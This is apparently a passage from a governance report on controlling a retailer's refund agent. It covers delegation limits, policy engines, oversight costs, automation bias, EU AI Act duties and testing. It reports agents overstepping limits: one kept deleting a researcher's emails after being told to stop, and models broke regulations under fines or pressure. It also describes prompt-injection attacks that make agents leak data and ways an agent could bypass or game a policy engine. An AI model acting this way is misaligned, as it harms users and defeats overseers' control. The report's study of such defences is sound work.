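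Delegation can also let agents together exceed what a user authorised, even if each stays within its own limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, but it delegates the task to two purchasing agents that may each buy one, and the user gets two. *Concordat* (2026), a software system for coordinating agents, avoids this by reducing an agent's budget by whatever amount it gives to another agent. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget. The developers fixed the error, but it shows that a bug in the code that enforces a limit can make the limit fail.

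*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a more general design. Each time one agent delegates to another, software outside the model gives the second agent only the permissions that the delegating agent and the new role share, and carries forward every prohibition. The software also records earlier actions, so it can block a prohibited combination such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider.

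Muruaga tested the design by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, so the test didn't rely on a model to resist manipulation. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated attacks, the success rate of attempts to send data out fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four settings. A separate check of whether actions fitted the declared task cut successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%. The controls also lowered task performance by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two configurations. They block only combinations that someone has thought to prohibit, and they don't check the details of every action. The design could stop version C from emailing customer records to a stranger, but not from paying €90 to someone who was owed nothing.

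### Withdrawing authority

An organisation also needs a way to withdraw an agent's authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends that withdrawal cancel the agent's active credentials, stop pending actions and, where applicable, trigger the deletion of data. Surapani and colleagues list events that should prompt withdrawal, including a leaked credential, a changed model and an unusual pattern of requests. They suggest treating suspension and retirement as separate steps and keeping the agent's records in both cases. They also recommend new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because its powers can grow without any change to its code.

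Withdrawal can stop only actions that haven't happened yet. If the retailer suspends version C, it can cancel refunds still waiting in a queue. As Zhou and Zhang explain, however, cancelling the agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that another service has already received, and nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. The retailer therefore needs the bank's cooperation to stop a payment in progress.

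### Rules that take earlier actions into account

A cap on each refund ignores all the others. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that judge an agent's next action in light of what it has already done. They express each rule as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, with registered details such as its purpose and owner. P is its path, the steps it has completed in the current task. The proposed next action is s*, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule. A program called a policy engine calculates this probability before the agent acts. It then lets the agent continue, pauses it for a correction or human approval, or ends the task. The function must return the same result for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce the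 decision.

With several rules, the engine combines the results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If three rules each return 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. Kaptein and colleagues call this score the probability of breaking at least one rule, which is correct only if the violations are independent. Two nearly identical rules that each return 0.5 would give a combined score of 0.75, although the true probability would be close to 0.5.

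Under the framework, written instructions make a bad action less likely but can't block it. Fixed permissions can block it, but they usually depend only on which agent is acting and the type of action it proposes. If version C may both read customer records and send email, fixed permissions will let it email those records to a stranger. A rule over the agent's path of actions can allow either action alone but block outside email once the agent has read the records.

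### Sixty refunds of 90 euros

Suppose a fraudster submits 60 linked refund requests of €90 each. Every refund is below the €100 cap, so version C pays all 60, for a total of €5,400. The retailer then limits linked refunds to €5,000 a day. The rule returns 1 if the proposed refund would bring the day's total above €5,000, and 0 otherwise. Since each request is a separate task, the earlier payments are in the shared record Σ and not in the path P. The rule allows 55 refunds, worth €4,950, and refuses the 56th because it would bring the total to €5,040.

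The retailer has still lost €4,950. If the fraudster submits the other five requests the next morning, after the total resets, the loss reaches the full €5,400. A stricter rule could pause payments after five linked refunds, when the loss is only €450, but it would also delay refunds to an honest business customer with many returns.

The rule also depends on recognising that the refunds are linked. The retailer might match them by bank account or delivery address, but a fraudster can vary both. *Cordon* (2026) makes the general point that a control can't reliably tell an acceptable history from a prohibited one if the two look identical in the information it has. Applying the limit to all refunds would avoid having to find links but would block honest customers. If version C approved 8,000 refunds a month averaging €40, they would total about €10,700 a day, and it would reach the limit before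 paying half of each day's refunds.

Simultaneous payments can also exceed the limit. Suppose version C has paid 54 linked refunds, worth €4,860, and two copies of it each check the total before either pays another €90. Both calculate a new total of €4,950 and both pay, which brings the real total to €5,040. To prevent this, the system has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that does this for limits on both single transactions and totals, then issues a single-use credential.

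If the payment service stops responding after a request, the retailer should keep the €90 reserved until it knows whether the payment went through. Giving each refund an identifier that stays the same across retries can help the service reject a duplicate. But as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may change its plan after a failure. If version C splits the refund into two payments of €45, the original identifier may no longer match.

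Even a perfectly enforced limit on payments does not restrict store credit or replacement goods unless the retailer counts their value toward the limit. It also does not protect customers from wrongful refusals, because a refusal adds nothing to the total.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how many violations their approach would prevent or how much useful work it would block. Two of the three work for Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. The engine's current scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities. The shared record may also lag when many agents act at once, so two copies of version C could exceed a joint limit. An agent that can write and run its own code might bypass the engine, and an agent could also learn to keep each step below the threshold. For version C, a simple rule that adds up payments would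 avoid most of the difficulty with probabilities, but it would still need a complete and current record.

### How models treat rules in their instructions

Instructions are easier to write than payment controls, but models don't always follow them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing chatbot, recommending one of five vendors for toner cartridges. The instructions asked for good value and mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. Two vendors had the relevant certificate and charged $5,200 and $5,800. The other three charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered sooner. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fine for breaking it, and the pressure from managers and employees, and ran each version 25 times per model.

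When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified vendors and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding a small fine with a low chance of enforcement reduced compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. These models apparently began to weigh the fine against the savings. Five models still complied every time.

Pressure had larger effects when the instructions described the regulation neutrally instead of giving a command. When the instructions included a manager's blanket authorisation, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. When an employee cited an urgent deadline and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9% of the time. An instruction to obey all laws, regardless of what users asked, fully restored compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

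Without the added pressure, overall compliance across all wordings and fines ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. The models broke a clear rule less often than these figures suggest, because one of the three wordings stated that certified vendors were not mandatory. They also only recommended vendors, so they were closer to version B than to version C, and the study did not include the strongest current models. Still, compliance dropped after the small fine even though the requirement was explicit. A retailer that tells version C both its refund cap and how rarely anyone audits refunds could create the same problem.

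In 96% of 6,743 violations, the chatbot's explanation mentioned the regulation, so an employee who read the recommendation could often notice the conflict before buying, but Version C may pay before anyone reads its explanation. These results support IMDA's preference for enforcing limits through software and reserving instructions for matters that need judgement.

### Responsibility within a team of agents

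Dividing a task among several agents can weaken safety even if they all use the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

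The teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A retailer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same team on a different task.

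Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, discover that it harmed patients or try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the single agent's estimated advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

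Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification and one programmer agent served as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. With every model tested, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers, so the remedy needs testing on other companies' models.

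Giving one agent power over every file conflicts with granting each agent only the access it needs. If the retailer split version C into separate agents for orders, fraud checks and payments, it could appoint a lead agent that can read the whole case and stop a payment but can't make one. The study didn't test a lead with such limited powers, so the retailer would need to check whether it works as well.

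### Which instruments require these steps

Kaptein and colleagues connect their framework to the AI Act's duties on risk management, logging, oversight and security. Those duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a provider could meet them without using rules over sequences of actions. The table compares voluntary guidance with binding EU rules for ordinary refunds and for the retailer's instalment-credit agent.

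| Step | Voluntary guidance | EU law: ordinary refunds | EU law: instalment credit from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List actions and rank their risks | IMDA; six cyber agencies | No rule specific to agents | AI Act requires risk management, but not a list of actions |
| Grant the least access | IMDA; six cyber agencies | GDPR limits the use of personal data | GDPR, plus the AI Act's security requirements |
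| Limit amount, rate and duration | IMDA, without figures | None | No set limits |
| Identify the agent and who is responsible | IMDA; six cyber agencies on identity | No separate identity required for the agent | AI Act requires registration of the system and competent overseers |
| Withdraw authority | IMDA | No general duty | AI Act requires a way for people to interrupt the system |
| Judge actions in sequence | IMDA recommends testing whole sequences | None | No express requirement |

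The GDPR requires the retailer to use only the personal data it needs and to keep that data secure. These requirements support giving version C access to one order instead of a customer's entire history, but they don't limit how much money the agent may pay.

If a credit agent is already on the market by then, the AI Act duties in the last column apply only after its design changes significantly. British banks that use lending agents are already subject to the FCA's rules.

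## Keeping human oversight workable

Under the limits above, version C pays small refunds by itself, and an employee must approve larger ones. This approval prevents errors only if the employee has time to look at the case, enough information to notice a mistake, and the authority to refuse.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, supervise the agent while it works and interrupt when something goes wrong, or review the work afterwards.

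| Form of oversight | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Someone must be available whenever the agent stops | What the action will do and which earlier steps led to it | To refuse, even if this slows the work |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | Steady attention, though one person can watch many cases | A live view of the agent's work, with alerts for unusual patterns | To stop the agent at once, without asking a manager |
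| Review afterwards | Can wait, but only while an error is still correctable | The full record of the case | To reverse the decision and have the agent changed |

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee agents. The developers monitored agents live and reviewed their work afterwards, but they also did much of their oversight before the agents acted, by restricting them and planning tasks with them. The interviews show which methods developers use, but not how well each one works.

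*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that the overseer must have fitting intentions, as well as information and authority. For example, if the retailer pays employees a bonus for each case they clear, they have a reason to approve whatever version C proposes.

### The cost of reviewing 10,000 decisions

Suppose an employee needs two minutes to review one of version C's decisions. Reviewing all 10,000 takes 333 hours a month, the work of about two full-time employees. Now suppose version C takes eight actions per request and an employee approves each one in 30 seconds. The 80,000 approvals take 667 hours a month, the work of more than four full-time employees. If deciding a case with version B also takes an employee two minutes, the retailer would need twice as many employees to approve every action by version C as to run version B.

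Reviewers also miss some errors. If 2% of the decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they find 120 of the 200 errors and miss 80. At €30 an hour, 333 hours of review cost €10,000, or about €83 for each error caught. That is more than twice the average refund of €40 assumed earlier, so the retailer would lose money by checking every small refund for overpayment. The calculation is different for a refund of €4,000, or for a customer wrongly refused money they need.

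The 60% catch rate is the least certain number here. In experiments, reviewers caught from about 14% to 76% of errors, depending on who they were, what they saw and how rare the errors were.

### Automation bias

One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Refund software can easily add the same extra effort, for example by letting employees accept a decision with one click but requiring them to write a paragraph to overrule it.

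Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers invented the suggestions, the experiment can't show how often a real product misleads doctors.

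Other studies find much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed it in about 7% of cases, and AI help improved their performance overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A reviewer can therefore make version C's results worse by overruling correct decisions.

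The choice of participants may explain part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker evidence of it or none. The retailer's experienced staff may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the volunteers in most experiments. But in all these studies, the system advises a person who then decides, as in version B. Someone approving version C's actions also has to work out what the agent did in earlier steps.

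### Experiments on approving agents' actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven, almost exactly the rate assumed for the refund reviewers. One of the seven was a harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed, and without it the rate is 68%. But more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the session took about 11 minutes. An employee who reviews refunds all day, when only one in fifty is wrong, will probably be less alert.

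Oversight also depends on what the reviewer sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the tool is permitted, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

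Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. The last column of the table applies their error rates to version C's 200 wrong and 9,800 correct decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time | Applied to version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | 110 errors pass; 817 correct decisions stopped |
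| The exact tool and inputs as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds | 87 pass; 980 stopped |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds | 65 pass; 1,225 stopped |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | 48 pass; 1,388 stopped |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, since the estimated range includes zero. With each of the two fullest screens, reviewers still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on links across several steps.

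The right-hand column is only a rough guide, but it shows a problem that catch rates don't measure. With the best screen, reviewers would stop about nine correct decisions for every error they caught, and each correct decision they stopped would delay a customer or need a second look. Reviewers who knew that 98% of decisions were correct would stop fewer, but would probably also miss more errors.

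Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's larger study of whether people catch rare errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with Anthropic's coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the retailer's reviewers caught errors at the overall rate of 13.6%, about 173 of the 200 errors would remain.

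The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constant approval requests lead people to click without thinking, but points out that the check missed the other 11%. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the check stops attackers from hijacking the agent.

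People who review finished work can miss errors that cause no visible failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily noticed a fault when it made a test fail. When the code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed it, and some found evidence of it but misread it. A wrongly refused refund is similarly easy to miss, because the customer gets a polite explanation and no system reports an error. The retailer could make such errors visible by having separate software compare each refusal with the delivery date and the returns deadline.

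### How people use agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of real-world interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions on the company's coding agent had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when needed.

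That is plausible, but the data can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or whether the unattended sessions did more harm. People who stay with a product for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early. Software is unusually easy to supervise this way because developers can test code before releasing it, whereas version C's payments take effect immediately.

Across other companies' use of its models, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls and that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A model made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. The low share of irreversible actions is also weak evidence about any one deployment, because nearly half the calls were for software engineering, while version C makes a payment in most of its cases.

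According to Anthropic, users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its proposed plans. The difference suggests that people think harder about one substantial proposal than about a stream of small ones, although most individual commands are probably safe and people may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach. Showing the retailer's employee one proposed decision with its reasons would be better than showing eight separate actions.

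A high approval rate is also poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to their files. Because the sample contains only reports of problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

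### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

From December 2027, the AI Act's human oversight duties will apply to high-risk systems, such as a new instalment-credit agent, but not to ordinary refunds.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Removing an employee's approval from a credit system therefore affects what Article 14 requires of the provider, even though it doesn't change whether the system is high-risk.

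The vendor must enable overseers, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

The article doesn't generally require anyone to use these abilities before the system acts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the duty as requiring that a person can override the system, not that a person is present. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. A credit agent could therefore refuse loans without a person's prior approval under Article 14, although the GDPR may still entitle the applicant to human intervention.

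Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retailer, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions, and suspend the agent if following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles. In their reading, the provider must design for oversight and explain how to do it, but the deployer doesn't have to carry out the measures. They argue that the duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements, and that the monitoring duty requires only passive observation.

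The wording also supports a stricter reading. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" the oversight measures that the provider indicates, which seems to imply that deployers will implement those measures. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the duty, the credit retailer would also have to describe in its fundamental rights impact assessment how it implements human oversight under the instructions.

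The retailer's duty depends largely on the vendor's instructions. It is fairly definite if they state that a trained employee must examine every refusal before it goes out, but almost nonexistent if they recommend "appropriate oversight". Neither article limits how many cases one person may handle. The retailer could assign a competent, fully authorised employee to 10,000 credit applications a month, and to object, a regulator would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. Kaptein and colleagues similarly observe that a company could send every action to a reviewer for approval and satisfy the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose".

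The Act also only partly addresses automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that only providers have to help overseers stay aware of the bias, though deployers control many of its causes. For example, a warning that the vendor puts on the screen doesn't change the quotas that the retailer sets.

Article 14 may also demand things that vendors can't yet deliver. Gardhouse and colleagues object that it assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions. The vendor also needs detailed information about the underlying model, but the model company doesn't have to disclose it. A draft European standard is meant to turn the article into technical requirements. Panai and colleagues argue that applying it to agents means choosing the form of oversight case by case, and that no existing tool for controlling agents in operation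 does this adequately.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a way to apply the article to agents that act too fast for a person to follow. If people can't oversee an agent effectively just by reacting to what it does, the article's requirement of effective oversight would oblige providers to support limits that people set beforehand. On that reading, which no court has ruled on, a vendor selling a high-risk credit agent would have to let the retailer restrict the agent's authority.

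### When stopping and reversing fail

A stop button works only if someone presses it in time and the agent obeys. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox without asking and continued after being told to stop. The model processed both instructions as text, so a reliable stop has to work outside the model, by cutting off its access to the tools.

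An automatic stop has a different weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers must specify in advance which events will trigger it, which is hard for an agent that encounters new situations. A trigger based on total payments, for example, would miss a day of wrongful refusals. A human supervisor might notice them, but perhaps not soon enough. If 10,000 requests are spread evenly over 160 working hours, the agent handles about 63 an hour, so an error that goes unnoticed for two hours affects up to 125 customers. If version C clears a holiday backlog of 2,000 requests in its first hour, the supervisor may not notice an error until all of them have been processed. Supervisors also need to see what an agent is doing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

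Stopping the system partway through a task can also create errors. Suppose version C marks an order as refunded and the supervisor halts it before it sends the payment. The retailer's records would then show a refund that the customer never received. To reach a safe state, the surrounding software would have to finish or cancel each open case and give employees a list of the ones it couldn't resolve. Employees would then have to handle about 63 new requests an hour by hand. A supervisor who knows that nobody is available to do that may hesitate to stop the system.

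A rollback can only restore a system to a known earlier state, and it can't recover payments or emails already sent. The retailer can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If it held every refund for 24 hours, a supervisor who found an error in that time could cancel the affected payments. But every customer would wait a day longer, including the great majority whose refunds were correct.

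### Approving everything or only some actions

People use agents so that they don't have to do each step themselves, and Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that even effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine an agent's main value. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or in parallel. Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the refund figures support its argument on this point.

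The alternative is to require approval only for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly assigning a form of oversight to each type of action, such as transferring money, deleting data or sending external messages. The retailer would require approval only for large or unusual refunds.

Suppose it selects 500 of the 10,000 requests and gives an employee ten minutes for each, and the extra time raises the catch rate to 80%. The number of errors caught then depends on how many of the 200 errors are among those 500 requests. The table compares a selection that contains 60 errors with one that contains 10, which is no better than chance.

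| Arrangement | Staff hours a month | Errors left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all eight actions in every case | 667 | 80, if reviewers catch 60% |
| Review every decision for two minutes | 333 | 80, if reviewers catch 60% |
| Approve 500 well-chosen cases | 83 | 152 |
| Approve 500 cases chosen no better than chance | 83 | 192 |

Selective approval leaves more errors than full review, even when the retailer chooses well which decisions to review. But 95% of customers get an answer without waiting for an employee, and an employee sees every payment above €100 before it goes out. The retailer could spend another 50 hours on the 200 refused customers who ask for a person and still use only 40% of the hours that full review takes. It could also check a sample of the remaining decisions afterwards.

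Software can reduce the number of approvals in other ways. Confining the coding agent to a closed environment, where it can act without asking, cut its permission requests by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. This works better for code, which a developer can inspect before it leaves the environment, than for payments. A second model can also screen each action and send only the risky ones to a person. In Yan's experiment, such a model identified all seven overreach actions and reduced the requests from 18 to 10. But participants then approved 46% of the overreach it showed them, so screening still depends on the employee's judgment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with its automated check switched on.

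Yan also tested standing rules. Before the agent started work, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent tried to act, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions, fewer than people who had no rules and were asked to approve each action. The categories were broad and didn't include amounts, so participants couldn't allow small purchases and forbid large ones. The retailer's limits on version C avoid this problem by stating amounts.

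Any rule the retailer uses to select cases must also catch wrongful refusals, which a threshold based on the amount paid misses. The retailer should base the threshold on the amount the customer asked for, so that an employee sees a proposed refusal of a €4,000 request before the customer does.

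## Testing, recording and reporting what an agent does

If an employee approves 500 of version C's 10,000 monthly requests, the other 9,500 take effect before anyone looks at them. The retailer has to find errors in those requests by testing the agent before release and checking records of its work afterwards. If the agent causes serious harm, the retailer or its suppliers may also have to report the harm.

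### Testing whole tasks

The retailer can test version A by giving it 500 customer messages and having employees grade the drafts. Version A produces only drafts, so the grades cover all of its output. Grading version C's messages would reveal much less, because the agent could write a polite, accurate email about a €40 refund and then pay €400, pay twice or pay nothing.

A useful test of version C runs each request to the end. The vendor can build a copy of the order database with invented customers, and a payment service that records transfers without making them. After each run, the tester compares the ledger, the order records and the outgoing messages with the expected result. The tester also checks which files the agent opened and whether it stopped for approval when it should have. Some runs should include faults, such as a payment service that doesn't respond or an order record that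 contradicts the customer's message.

The tester should also repeat each request, as IMDA recommends. Suppose version C rejects a certain forged receipt 95% of the time. A single test would probably end in a correct rejection. But if each attempt is independent, a fraudster who submits the receipt ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one refund.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

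The earlier five-step calculation extends to tasks of any length. If n independent steps each succeed with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate of each step | 8 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

If each request takes eight steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, about 770 of the 10,000 requests would contain at least one wrong step. This is consistent with the 200 wrong decisions assumed earlier, because many wrong steps don't change the outcome. For example, the agent might search the wrong year, find nothing and search again.

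Steps are rarely independent in practice, but if each one succeeds in 99% of live requests, dependence can't make the eight-step result much worse. The share of requests completed without error ranges from 92%, if no request contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same requests.

A bigger problem is that the 99% figure may be too high. Testers often test a step with correct inputs, but in live use the previous step may pass it a wrong order number. Attackers also look for inputs that make the agent fail. And if the agent misreads a clause of the returns policy, a test set without any customers to whom the clause applies won't reveal the mistake.

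### What Project Vend adds

Anthropic's shop experiments, called Project Vend, illustrate how much a result depends on the length and setting of the test. In the first experiment, published in June 2025, the agent lost money. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that it also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. A tester who graded a few separate answers about stock or prices would probably have missed these failures.

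For the second experiment, published in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and better oversight tools, and added a second agent as "CEO". It also had the shop agent check prices and delivery times before making customers an offer. Anthropic changed so much at once that it is hard to tell which change most improved results in its own offices. None of the changes prevented the losses at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the agent ordered live fish for the vending machine.

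The models are now old, so the experiments can't show how often a current agent would fail. But they suggest that a retailer should test version C with people trying to get money out of it, as well as with cooperative staff.

### Accuracy and consistency under Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The article won't apply to version C's refunds, but from December 2027 it will apply to a new instalment-credit agent.

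Accuracy is a good measure for a credit score because the provider can compare predicted defaults with actual ones and publish the result. An agent's work is harder to score because a task may have several acceptable approaches, and the agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Suppose the credit agent makes the correct decision on 980 of 1,000 test applications but opens another customer's bank records in 15 of those 980. Its accuracy is 98%, but it completed only 96.5% of the applications correctly and within its authority. The published figure may also stop applying once the retailer gives the agent access to more data.

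Consistency is also an unreliable measure of whether an agent works properly. One agent may check an applicant's income first and another identity first, and both may be right. An agent can also be consistently wrong, for example by refusing every applicant with two surnames. The retailer needs similar applicants to get similar outcomes and the agent to stay within its authority each time, whatever order it works in.

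Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency fit agents badly and that robustness comes closest to the real concern. In Article 15, robustness means resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This covers the unresponsive payment service and the contradictory order record. Gardhouse and colleagues add that developers still find it hard to make agents robust.

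The Act also gives little help with turning these words into tests. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue that the Act assumes evaluators can break "accuracy" down into measurable criteria but offers limited guidance on how. They work for an audit firm that sells such measurements. Their main example uses published results on how often an early version of GPT-4 revealed an email address from the text it was given. The model never did so in the basic test, but it did so 51% of the time when the prompt included one example of such a disclosure and 84% of the time when it included three.

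The average of the three results would be 45%, which matches none of the tests and hides how easily the protection failed. The firm therefore grades a system by its worst result and notes whether the problem appeared in one test or several. For version C, a vendor could likewise report separate results for ordinary requests, unusual requests and deliberate fraud, because an agent that handles every honest customer correctly could score 98% overall even if it pays every competent fraudster.

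### What developers disclose about testing

A retailer that wants to see a vendor's safety tests will often find none published. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 prominent agents and wrote to their developers. They found no published internal safety test results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

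Developers may have run tests without publishing them, and some may have published more since the researchers gathered their data in 2025. But a buyer can't rely on results it hasn't seen. The retailer can ask for them under a confidentiality agreement, and should check whether they cover the model alone or the agent with its tools. Tests of the model alone don't show whether the payment limit works.

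### What an action log must contain

Testing covers situations that someone thought of beforehand. The retailer needs an action log to find out what happened in a real case. The log records what the agent did, what inputs it had, on whose authority it acted and what the result was. Running the request again can't replace the log, because the agent may act differently and the order records may have changed.

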